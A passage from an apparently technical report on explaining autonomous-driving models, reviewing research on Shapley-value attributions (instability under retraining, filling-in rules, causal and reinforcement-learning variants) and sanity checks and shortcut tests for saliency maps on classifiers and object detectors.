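There is some experimental evidence for neural networks, though not from driving. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small networks on a table of 30 tumour measurements and compared the SHAP rankings of all 435 pairs of measurements. In 87% of the pairs, the order reversed in more than a tenth of the comparisons between networks. When they explained a single network 20 times with different random samples, only 11% of the pairs were that unstable, so most of the disagreement came from retraining rather than from noise in the SHAP estimates.

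The 87% may still be somewhat too high, because the paper's experiments generally changed the test data along with the random seed. With the test data fixed, the number of unstable pairs for boosted trees fell from 162 to 102. The Shapley studies of trajectory prediction below include measurements on retrained trajectory predictors, which are closer to this report's subject.

The way to avoid this limit is to leave some pairs of inputs unranked. Caraker and colleagues train many models from different seeds, calculate the average size of each input's SHAP values in each model, and average the results over the models. As the number of models grows, the averages for interchangeable inputs converge, so the method reports a tie, while real differences in importance become clearer. On artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced the reversal rate within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%.

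On the tumour data, the method needed more models. For two measurements with a correlation of 0.98, the reversal rate was 45% with single models and 30% with averages of 25 models. The paper reports no reversals with averages of 50, but this is weak evidence because the experiment had only 50 models. Training 25 or 50 copies of an end-to-end driving model just to explain it would be expensive.

Averaging attributions over retrained copies describes what a training procedure tends to produce, whereas a crash inquiry usually concerns the one model that was in the vehicle. The theorem still allows a faithful ranking of that model's inputs, in the paper's narrow sense, because sorting the model's own attributions is enough. The average could even hide the cause of the crash. If half the copies rely on brake lights and half on the gap to the car ahead, the two inputs tie in the average, but a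 deployed planner that relied on brake lights alone would still fail behind a car whose lights were broken.

Caraker and colleagues state their theorem for importance averaged over many inputs. They also argue, with an extra independence assumption, that explanations of single events are on average at least as unstable under retraining. After a software update, the retrained planner may drive almost exactly like the old one but rely on different inputs, so an attribution from the crashed vehicle's model is not evidence about its replacement.

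## How the design of a Shapley calculation changes its answer

Two engineers can correctly calculate Shapley values for the same planner in the same scene and still get different results. Each has to decide what counts as a player, how to fill in missing players, which number to divide among the players, and how to approximate the sum over all coalitions (groups of players). Software often makes these choices by default, so someone looking at a chart of Shapley values may not know they were made.

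### What counts as a player

The choice of players affects the result of a Shapley calculation even when the model stays the same. For a model that uses camera images, the players could be pixels, regions, objects or whole cameras. For a trajectory predictor, they could be road users, time steps, or each road user at each time step.

In the braking example above, a lead car and a pedestrian each received 1 of the 2 units of braking. Suppose the planner receives the pedestrian twice, once from the camera and once from the lidar, and the two detections always agree. If the engineer counts them as separate players, the car, the camera detection and the lidar detection each receive ⅔. The car's share falls from 1 to ⅔ and the pedestrian's total rises to 4/3, although the planner brakes as before. A third sensor that also detected the pedestrian would reduce the car's share to ½.

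Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derived the general formula for duplicated inputs. They warn that two fairness audits of the same model could report different figures because one of them counts a redundant input as a player. If a model adds up the effects of its inputs, the duplicates split the original input's share and the other inputs keep theirs. A planner that brakes for the worst hazard doesn't add up effects, so duplicating one input can also change the shares of the others. Grouping all the evidence for one object into a single player avoids the problem, but then the values can't show which sensor mattered.

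### The road-sign example

Most of the theoretical dispute is about how to fill in missing players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. A car passes two junctions on its way to a destination, each with a sign showing an arrow and a distance. The first sign shows (right, 10 miles) and the second (left, 2 miles). The car turns the way the arrow points, and it sees each sign half the time.

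Let $v(S)$ be the probability that the car turns right when it knows only the inputs in $S$. Conditional filling-in draws the missing inputs from situations that match the known ones. Independent filling-in draws them from all situations, whatever the known inputs are. At the first junction, for a network that reads only the arrow, the two rules give:

| Known inputs | $v$, conditional | $v$, independent |
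|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arrow (right) | 1 | 1 |
| Distance (10 miles) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only in the third row. Under conditional filling-in, a distance of 10 miles implies a right arrow, because the car never sees 10 miles with a left arrow. Under independent filling-in, the arrow remains a coin toss. With two players there are two orders of arrival, so

$$\phi_{\text{arrow}} = \tfrac12\big[v(\text{arrow}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{distance})\big]$$

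With conditional filling-in, the arrow's attribution is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, and the distance's is also 0.25. With independent filling-in, the arrow's attribution is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the distance's is ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0. Under each method, the two attributions add up to 0.5, which is the probability of a right turn at this junction (1) minus the average probability (0.5).

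The conditional values measure how much each input would help an observer guess what the car will do, and the arrow and the distance help equally. The independent values measure how much the network's output changes when someone replaces one input and keeps the other. An engineer who wants to know whether the network uses the distance needs the independent values.

Other networks could drive in exactly the same way at these two junctions:

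| The network turns right if | Conditional values (arrow, distance) | Independent values (arrow, distance) |
|---|---|---|
| the arrow points right | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| the distance is 10 miles | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
| either condition holds | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| both conditions hold | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The conditional values are the same for all four networks, so they reflect the car's driving record more than the network inside it. The independent values differ between the arrow reader and the distance reader, but only because those networks respond differently to (right, 2 miles) and (left, 10 miles), two signs the car never encounters. Beechey and colleagues argue that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning, so they prefer conditional filling-in. They add that trained networks usually make some use of every input, so it matters less that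 independent filling-in gives unused inputs a value of zero.

### Conditional or independent filling-in

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the main argument for independent filling-in. They separate the features of the world from the numbers that someone feeds into the network. In the world, arrows and distances go together. But an experimenter can set the distance input to any value without affecting the arrow input, and this kind of change is what shows the network's dependence on the distance. In the notation of causal inference, where $do(\cdot)$ means setting a variable by hand, the average output after such a change is

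$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,\big|\,do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the missing inputs, drawn independently of the known ones. Janzing and colleagues use an example with the same arithmetic as the road signs, in which conditional filling-in gives ¼ to an input that the function ignores. They conclude that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP wrongly, but that the usual software is correct because it makes the simplifying assumption that inputs are independent.

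The objection to independent filling-in is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. If a planner receives its speed, the time gap to the car ahead and the distance to that car, the distance must equal the speed multiplied by the time gap. Independent filling-in breaks this rule in almost every sample, and training does not constrain the network's output on such inputs. Kumar and colleagues also cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real data but not on the artificial samples Kernel SHAP uses, so the attributions look fair. A developer could, in principle, hide a planner's reliance on some input in the same way.

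Conditional filling-in has practical problems as well as the conceptual one. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that taking the averages straight from recorded data can give every input the same value, whatever the network does. This happens when each value in a scene appears nowhere else in the data, as may well be true of a speed of 13.274 metres per second. Any one input then identifies the scene, so the first input added receives the entire difference from the average output and the others receive nothing. Each input comes first equally often, so averaging over all orders gives them equal values.

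They tested this on a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten measurements of each patient. The model used only three of the measurements, but conditional filling-in gave the other seven nonzero attributions too, and a tiny amount of noise in the data would have made all ten attributions equal. Averaging over similar patients instead of exact matches reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar patients must be to be included.

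Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace missing inputs with values from one chosen baseline, and they prove that only the resulting method satisfies an extended list of axioms. But the result depends on the baseline, and a planner has no neutral one. Mixing an input image with a baseline image also produces unrealistic pictures. Sundararajan and Najmi also found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness claim. A rule that always adds the inputs in one fixed order also satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, so the Shapley formula is unique only if symmetry is also required.

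Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and independent filling-in a "catch-22" and recommend neither as a general solution. The dispute continues. *shapr* (2025) describes software for conditional values and warns that independent ones mislead when inputs are strongly dependent. *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises independent filling-in for overemphasising a model's algebraic structure at the expense of statistical structure. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats the conditional version as standard, but notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown and must be approximated for each coalition. In a driving log with thirty road users, that would mean modelling how any subset of them moves given any other subset.

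Janzing and colleagues have the better argument for an engineer who wants to know which inputs a network uses, because even with unlimited data, the engineer cannot use conditional values to distinguish a network that uses the arrow from one that uses the distance. But the independent values are only as meaningful as the network's behaviour on the artificial inputs, so the engineer should check what those inputs look like.

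### Causal filling-in

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the $do$ notation but apply it to the world instead of to the network's inputs. When a coalition fixes an input, everything that the input causes changes with it, while its own causes stay as they were. (The terms are confusing. "Interventional" usually refers to Janzing and colleagues' independent version, but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for the causal one.)

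Take the planner described earlier, which brakes when it sees the brake lights of the car ahead. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in half of all scenes, the car ahead brakes in exactly those scenes, and the planner ignores the pedestrian. The numbers have the same pattern as the road signs, but now one input causes the other:

| Filling-in | Pedestrian | Brake lights |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.5 |
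| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal, with causes always added first | 0.5 | 0 |

The causal version credits the pedestrian because making him step out would turn on the brake lights, which would make the planner brake. Heskes and colleagues call this an indirect effect. Filling in features independently captures only direct effects, so it misses root causes.

The causal values are different for the road signs because the arrow and the distance both depend on the junction's location, and neither causes the other. Repainting the distance on a sign would not change its arrow, so for the arrow reader the causal values are 0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance, the same as the independent ones. Conditional filling-in gives the same values in both cases because the statistics are the same.

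The last row of the table uses a variant by Frye and colleagues that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. It gives the pedestrian all the credit, which may be closest to how people assign blame in a chain of events. The variant is also fragile. Heskes and colleagues describe a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of ¼. If someone specifies that the first input comes before the second but has no causal effect on it, the values change to 0 for the first and ½ for the second.

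Both causal versions need a causal diagram, which the data alone can't supply. Heskes and colleagues allow partial diagrams, but someone still has to decide, for example, whether the lead car braked because of the pedestrian or because of a red light that also stopped the traffic. Kumar and colleagues consider the sensitivity of Frye and colleagues' method to such prior knowledge a significant limitation. In the table, the pedestrian gets between half and all of the credit for braking, even though the planner cannot respond to pedestrians. That is a reasonable account of why the vehicle slowed down, but in safety work it would be dangerous to treat it as a description of the planner.

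### Actions, outcomes and predictions

The third decision is which number to share out. Beechey and colleagues work this out for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its policy $\pi(s,a)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the total of its future rewards, and many systems also learn to predict the return. Beechey and colleagues define a separate value function for each of the three:

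- For *behaviour*, $v(S)$ is the average probability of the action over states that match the known inputs, weighted by how often the policy visits them. For continuous actions such as steering angles, the policy's mean action replaces the probability.
- For *outcomes*, $v(S)$ is the return to expect if the system knows only the inputs in $S$ whenever it is in the state under study, but has full information everywhere else.
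- For *predictions*, $v(S)$ is the average predicted return over the matching states.

In the road-sign example, each turn costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10. At the first junction, left and right lead to the destination by equally long routes, for a return of 8. At the second, turning left earns 9, while turning right takes the car off the map and costs 1. With conditional filling-in, the arrow and the distance always receive equal values:

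| Value of the arrow, and of the distance | Action taken | Expected return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction (right, 10 miles) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction (left, 2 miles) | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the arrow makes a right turn more likely and has no effect on the return, but it lowers the predicted return from the average of 8.5 to 8. At the second junction, a car that guessed would expect a return of (9 − 1)/2 = 4, so the information is worth 5 points, or 2.5 for each input. If the car uses only the arrow when information is missing, the arrow gets all 5 points.

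These distinctions matter because several earlier studies applied SHAP to networks that predict returns. Beechey and colleagues warn against reading such results as explanations of behaviour. In their noughts-and-crosses example, both sides play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw and the predicted return is always zero. Every square then has a Shapley value of zero for the prediction, even when the system must block a winning line. The Shapley values for outcomes are highest for the two squares the opponent holds in that line.

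They also prove that the conditional Shapley values for behaviour average to zero over all the states a policy visits, because the average of $v(S)$ over those states is the same for every coalition $S$ and adding an input doesn't change it. An engineer who averages the Shapley values for distance over a long drive will get zero even if distance matters at every junction, so a summary needs to average absolute values or cover a narrower set of states.

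The outcome version seems the most relevant for accident investigation, but it is also the hardest to calculate, because the investigator needs a simulator good enough to predict what would have happened if the vehicle had acted differently. Another option, discussed below with the studies of trajectory prediction, is to divide up the error of a forecast.

### Approximating the sum

As inputs are added, the number of coalitions soon becomes too large for an exact calculation, and in reinforcement learning each coalition's value is an average over many states. The simplest shortcut is random sampling. To estimate the Shapley value of one input, the computer puts the inputs in a random order and draws two random states: one that matches the state being explained on every input earlier in the order, and one that also matches it on the input itself. Over many repetitions, the average difference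 between the outputs for these two states approaches the Shapley value. The computer must repeat this procedure for each new state and whenever the policy changes.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, spread the computation across states by training two extra networks, a method they call FastSVERL. The first network receives a state with some inputs masked and learns to predict the policy's full-information action probability. Different states can look the same once masked, so the network learns their average, which is the conditional value function. The second network outputs a value for every input at once. It is trained to make the values in each coalition $S$ add up to $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$, and a final correction makes the total over all inputs exact. After training, a single pass through the second network explains any state.

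They tested it mainly on versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. In the smallest, with 8 inputs and 53 states, they could calculate the exact values, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would be large next to the values of 0.25 in the road-sign example. The largest version had 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, yet the two networks needed only about 1.2 million and 0.7 million training updates. Exact values could not be calculated at that size, so the experiment shows that training converges but not that the values are right. Errors also accumulate, because the second network learns from the first network's approximations.

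A variant replaces the first network with one matching state, drawn at random each time. In the smallest game, this halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training on exact values. However, matching states are easy to find in a board game but not in driving, where speeds and positions vary continuously and no two scenes are identical. Beechey and Şimşek name continuous states as a key challenge and suggest learning a model of the states that the policy visits. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same difficulty with sparse data.

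### Varying the choices separately

*MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) is a benchmark that varies these choices separately on data with both spatial and temporal structure. It has five artificial datasets, some imitating human skeletons in motion, with 5 or 17 joints over 16 or 20 time steps. Papillon and colleagues designed the datasets' statistics, so they could calculate the exact fill-in for any coalition under both the conditional and the independent rule. With up to 12 players, they could also calculate the exact Shapley values. They trained up to three types of classifier on each dataset and compared ten attribution methods, using time windows, joints, or each joint in each window as players.

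The table shows some results for the simplest dataset and for a walking skeleton whose movements repeat. The error is 1 minus the correlation between estimated and true values, so 0 is perfect. Each method is compared with the true values for its own filling-in rule.

| Dataset and filling-in method | Time windows | Joints | Joint in each window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest: copied from other sequences (independent) | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
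| Simplest: generative network (conditional) | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Simplest: draws from the true distribution (conditional) | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Walking: copied from other sequences (independent) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Walking: generative network (conditional) | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Walking: draws from the true distribution (conditional) | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

(The generative network can beat draws from the true distribution because each method averages only five draws, and less varied draws may land closer to the true average.)

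Papillon and colleagues conclude that the choice of players matters more than the filling-in method, but their clearest example better fits another of their findings, that generative filling-in helps only when the generative model is accurate. In that example, a walking skeleton, the generative network's error falls from 0.87 with time windows as players to 0.22 with joints. They argue that windows are meaningless players in repetitive motion because each contains the same information. But draws from the true distribution had an error of only 0.22 with the same windows, so most of the 0.87 seems to come from a generative network that modelled the walking badly.

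A method's measured error also depends on which ground truth it is compared with. Filling in zeros gives the exact independent values in these datasets because every input averages zero. For time windows in the simplest dataset, this method has an error of 0 against the independent truth but 0.25 against the conditional truth. Some earlier benchmarks compared every method with the conditional truth, so they counted it as an error when a method estimated the independent values instead.

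Sampling also adds noise, and with 68 players even the reference values were approximate. Two sets of them, each computed from 8,192 coalitions, differed by about 0.12 on the same error scale, and raising the number to 32,768 cut the difference to about 0.03. The methods under test used only 2,048 coalitions, so small differences between them at this level of detail mean little.

Papillon and colleagues had no known correct attributions for recordings of walking patients, heartbeats and everyday sounds, so they used two scores based on removing inputs. For time windows in the walking data, copying values from other sequences did better on one score, while filling in averages did better on the other.

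None of the data comes from driving, but the input of a trajectory predictor has a similar form, with road users in place of joints. The warning about time windows probably applies to driving too, since the past positions of a car at constant speed are almost as redundant as the steps of a walk. The error figures probably don't apply, because a skeleton always has the same joints while road users come and go, and because the benchmark's networks classify sequences instead of forecasting paths.

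The benchmark also averages its fill-ins and then runs the network once on the average, whereas SHAP runs the network on every fill-in and averages the outputs. The difference may be small for smooth skeleton data. In traffic, if a missing pedestrian could be on the left or the right pavement, averaging the two positions puts him in the middle of the road, and the planner brakes for a situation that is in neither fill-in.

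## Controlled tests of saliency maps on classifiers and object detectors

Nobody knows what the correct saliency map is for an ordinary photograph and a network with millions of parameters. Researchers can still test a map by making a change that should affect a faithful map in a predictable way. They can destroy what the network has learned and check whether the map changes, plant a shortcut in the training images and check whether the map reveals it, or alter the image slightly and check whether the map stays the same. Most of these experiments use image classifiers.

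### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two best-known tests. The first computes a trained network's saliency map for an image, replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computes the map again. It repeats this layer by layer toward the input until all the weights are random. (In a variant, only one layer at a time is random and the others keep their trained weights.) If the map hardly changes as the weights are randomized, it cannot be showing what the network learned. The largest network in the study was Inception v3, trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and randomizing all its weights took 17 steps.

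In the second test, the experimenter shuffles the labels of the training images, so a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7. A large network can still learn the shuffled labels of more than 95% of these images, but only by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The experimenter then compares this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by eye, by the rank correlation of their pixels, and by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Their tests included Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network.

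| Method | After scrambling the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changed | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and became more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still highlighted |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, outline of the object remained | Signs changed, outline remained |

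Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also stayed almost the same when the weights were scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass and the two guided methods fail.

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the maps keep their signs. With signs, the correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but with absolute values it stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several more randomization steps. Grad-CAM's pass isn't clear-cut either, because its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals, as measured by SSIM, as Guided Backpropagation's maps did.

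### Why some maps resemble edge drawings

Guided Backpropagation became popular because its maps are crisp. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that they are crisp because the method partly copies the input image. The argument starts with a network whose convolutional filters are random. Let $y$ be a small patch of the image and $w$ a filter whose weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. A ReLU passes the filter's signal on only if $w^{T}y$ is positive, and the average of the filters that get through, counting the others as zero, is

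$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w^{T}y>0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

In an untrained network, the filters that respond to an image patch are those that happen to resemble it slightly, and averaging them cancels out everything except that resemblance. A plain gradient gives about half of these filters a negative weight, so the resemblances cancel too and the map is noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative half, so the resemblances add up and the map reproduces the input, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

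In a trained network, the filters of the first layer mostly respond to edges. Patches without edges therefore drop out of a Guided Backpropagation map, leaving something like a line drawing that depends little on the chosen class. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and the two maps differed far less with Guided Backpropagation than with plain gradients.

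Plain gradients can look like edges as well. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over the whole image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform region, such as a clear sky, this activation pattern is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant and changes only where the image does.

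Integrated Gradients maps resemble the input for a simpler reason. The method multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between each pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel receives zero attribution whatever the network does. A pedestrian in black clothing at night would therefore receive almost no attribution, even if the planner braked because of his silhouette.

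### What passing or failing establishes

A map may change little after randomisation because of the images used in the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that in a picture of a digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A map of a trained network should highlight it, and a map of a random network may reasonably do the same, so their similarity shows nothing about the method. In causal terms, the choice of task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses.

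Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on a different part of the image. In one, half the digits had their bottom half deleted, and the network had to recognise which ones. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and one network learned to name the digit and another the shape. A third task paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the tasks with several objects it highlighted the right one. The evidence is example maps rather than statistics, but a street scene is more like these images with several objects than like a single digit. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test, run properly, is too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

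Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found flaws in the layer-by-layer randomization test. One is the similarity measure, SSIM. It contains the covariance of the two maps, which is zero on average for unrelated noise, so a method that outputs pure noise gets a nearly perfect score on the test. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are noisy, which helps them pass.

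The other flaw is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, however random the upper layers are, and a faithful map must leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained correlated with the original ones. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of equal size, their theorem implies that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing it under random weights.

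Binder and colleagues started from the puzzling result that Guided Backpropagation fails the weight test but finds regions that matter more to the network's answer than those found by the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They measured this by blurring the regions that each method ranked highest in 1,000 photographs. (Such removal scores have their own problems, which the next section discusses.) Guided Backpropagation may do well here simply because it draws the edges of the object, which is usually what the classifier relies on. Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only as a yes-or-no check and never to rank methods.

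*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to fix the test in two ways. The first averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that noise in the maps no longer improves a method's result. Gradient methods did worse on this version, and the gap between the best and worst methods narrowed, though only from about 0.38 to 0.34 SSIM for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another. The second scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes. None of the ten attribution methods was best across all the networks and datasets. The original test is still in use, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of fidelity.

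After these corrections, a failure is still informative if the experimenter scrambled every layer, kept the signs of the attributions, and used images that contain more than the one relevant object. It shows that the map does not depend on what the network learned, so the map can't be used to find the network's faults. A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, as gradient noise also does. The check takes little compute, and an engineer could run it on a planner by computing the same heatmap for an untrained copy. If that heatmap also highlights the cars and lane markings, their appearance in the original is not evidence that the planner has learned to use them.

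### Object detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues extended both tests to detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). They used Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0, all trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They applied four saliency methods to each detector: Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, and a SmoothGrad version of each, which averages the maps from noisy copies of the image. For every detected object, they computed one map for the class score and one for each of the four box coordinates, such as the left edge.

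After scrambling the detector's weights, they measured SSIM and judged the maps by eye on six criteria. A method gained a point if, for example, the texture of the map changed or the scrambled detector's map spread over several objects. It lost a point if the scrambled detector's map looked like an edge drawing, highlighted only the object in question, or contained artefacts such as a checkerboard pattern. A method also got a bonus point for any positive result, so the highest possible score was 7.

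| Detector | Guided Backpropagation (both versions) | Integrated Gradients (both versions) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. The table fits this, but part of the difference arises because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has no negative values to remove and becomes the plain gradient. The Guided Backpropagation column therefore compares two methods as well as different detectors. For Integrated Gradients, the detectors differ by only two points on a scale that relies on visual judgement of 15 images.

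The paper is also inconsistent about what passed its tests. It judges from the SSIM results and the visual changes that every combination passes the weight test, but its conclusion describes the SSD maps as insensitive to the weights. The conclusion also states that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests, although the label test used only an SSD detector. That detector was trained to find debris in sonar images, once with correct annotations and once with random classes and distorted boxes, and all the methods passed the label test.

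The main advice that carries over to driving is to repeat the test for each combination of detector and method, because a good result for Integrated Gradients on one detector is weak evidence that it will do well on another. Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that sensitivity varied between object classes, so a method that passes the test on cars would need a separate check on cyclists.

### Planted shortcuts

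In a famous 2019 success for heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a classifier of horse photographs relied on a photographer's watermark, which appeared mostly on pictures of horses. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit. The resulting map highlighted the watermark, but nobody had checked whether it would also have done so if the network had not learned to use the watermark.

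Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran this comparison with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the data. The first had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second had it on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five random starting points. The table gives the percentage of cat–dog pairs in which the network rated the dog's picture as more dog-like.

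| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first group of networks clearly used the watermark, since they did much worse once it stopped predicting the answer. All five methods (Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two forms of LRP, and an older relative of Guided Backpropagation) highlighted the watermark for all three groups, although only the first group's maps should have highlighted it strongly if heatmaps reveal shortcuts. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while how the network had been trained explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge filter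 that doesn't use the network. The methods also gave the watermark substantially less importance when Clark and colleagues encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones.

Some of this highlighting may be legitimate. The networks that had never seen a watermark did somewhat worse when it appeared, so it affected their output. Those trained with watermarks on half the images may have learned to subtract the watermark to see the animal behind it. Their output would then depend on those pixels even though the watermark reveals nothing about the class. Clark and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is informative about the correct answer, which is a different standard from faithfulness. They also discarded the signs of the attributions and did not test Grad-CAM. Even so, a heatmap that highlights a billboard does not show that the planner has learned a rule about billboards,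 because a planner without such a rule could produce much the same map.

Grad-CAM did well in a smaller demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, which adds a marker to the training images. On marked images, the brightest point of the map fell on the marker 96% of the time for plain gradients and 100% for Grad-CAM. On clean images, it fell on the same spot 56% of the time for plain gradients and 92% for Grad-CAM. The textbook reasonably treats the 92% as a success, because a network that relies on a marker in a fixed place can also learn from its absence. But a person who saw a bright patch over an empty corner would have to guess what was missing.

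In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether saliency maps help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and gave the images in one class a spurious signal, either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal only if it switched fewer than 10%.

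When the experimenters knew the signal and used images that contained it, maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation could locate the tag or the stripes. The maps were much less useful for the blur, which has no shape to highlight. On images without the signal, the maps of faulty and normal networks did not differ enough to reveal the fault reliably. Maps of normal networks also highlighted the tag when it was present, which produced false alarms. In a study with 200 people, none of the explanations helped participants find a shortcut they had not been told about.

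*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts after all, and proposed a way to score any type of explanation on this task. A crash investigator who already suspects that a planner reacts to a certain advertisement can look for frames that contain it, but one who has only the recording of the crash doesn't know which feature to look for. The recording also won't show the relevant cue if the planner failed because a cue it relied on was absent.

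More recent work looks for shortcuts across many saliency maps at once. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides images into meaningful segments and tabulates the average saliency of each, which revealed a shortcut that barely affected accuracy. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides each image into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between three models over a whole dataset. Comparing models is a sensible way to address the watermark problem, because a bright edge that attracts attribution in every model cancels out. Using thousands of images could also reveal an effect of training that accounts for only 3% of the variation and is invisible in a single image.

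*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups attribution maps to find recurring patterns, which it treats as hypotheses about what the network relies on. It tests them by masking the suspicious regions or suppressing the corresponding internal features and measuring whether the network's performance changes.

### Small changes to the image

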